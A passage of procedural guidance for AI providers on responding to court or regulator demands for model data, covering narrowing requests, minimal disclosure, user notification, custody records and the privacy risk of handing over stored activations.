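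4. Ask what question the authority wants to answer, and negotiate accounts, dates and record types around it. "All internal model data" is rarely necessary. If negotiation fails, ask the court or regulator to narrow the demand before the deadline, since ignoring it may bring a fine.
5. Disclose the least revealing record that answers the question, and mark trade secrets when submitting it.
6. Notify the affected user or customer before disclosure, so that they can object, unless the law or a court forbids it. If a secrecy order has an end date, put the delayed notice in the calendar.
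7. Record what left the company, who received it and on what authority. When the case ends, lift the freeze and ask the recipient to confirm deletion.

The fifth step depends on the question:

| What the authority wants to know | What usually answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the company receive a warning? | Time of the alert, score, threshold and review record |
| What did the model tell the user? | The relevant part of the conversation |
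| Does the model behave this way in general? | Tests on invented prompts, or rates from a fixed query |
| Why did the agent act as it did? | A supervised replay with experts from both sides |
| Did the provider alter the evidence? | Hashes and the custody record |

The provider should hand over stored activations only if replay is impossible and the authority's question can't be answered without them. Even then, it should first offer to let the authority's expert analyse them in a secure environment. If the authority insists on a copy, the provider can limit it to the relevant tokens and one layer, encrypt it for a named recipient, and explain in writing that anyone with the model's weights may be able to reconstruct the conversation. Without that explanation, a judge may assume that a file of numbers is anonymous and put it on the public record.
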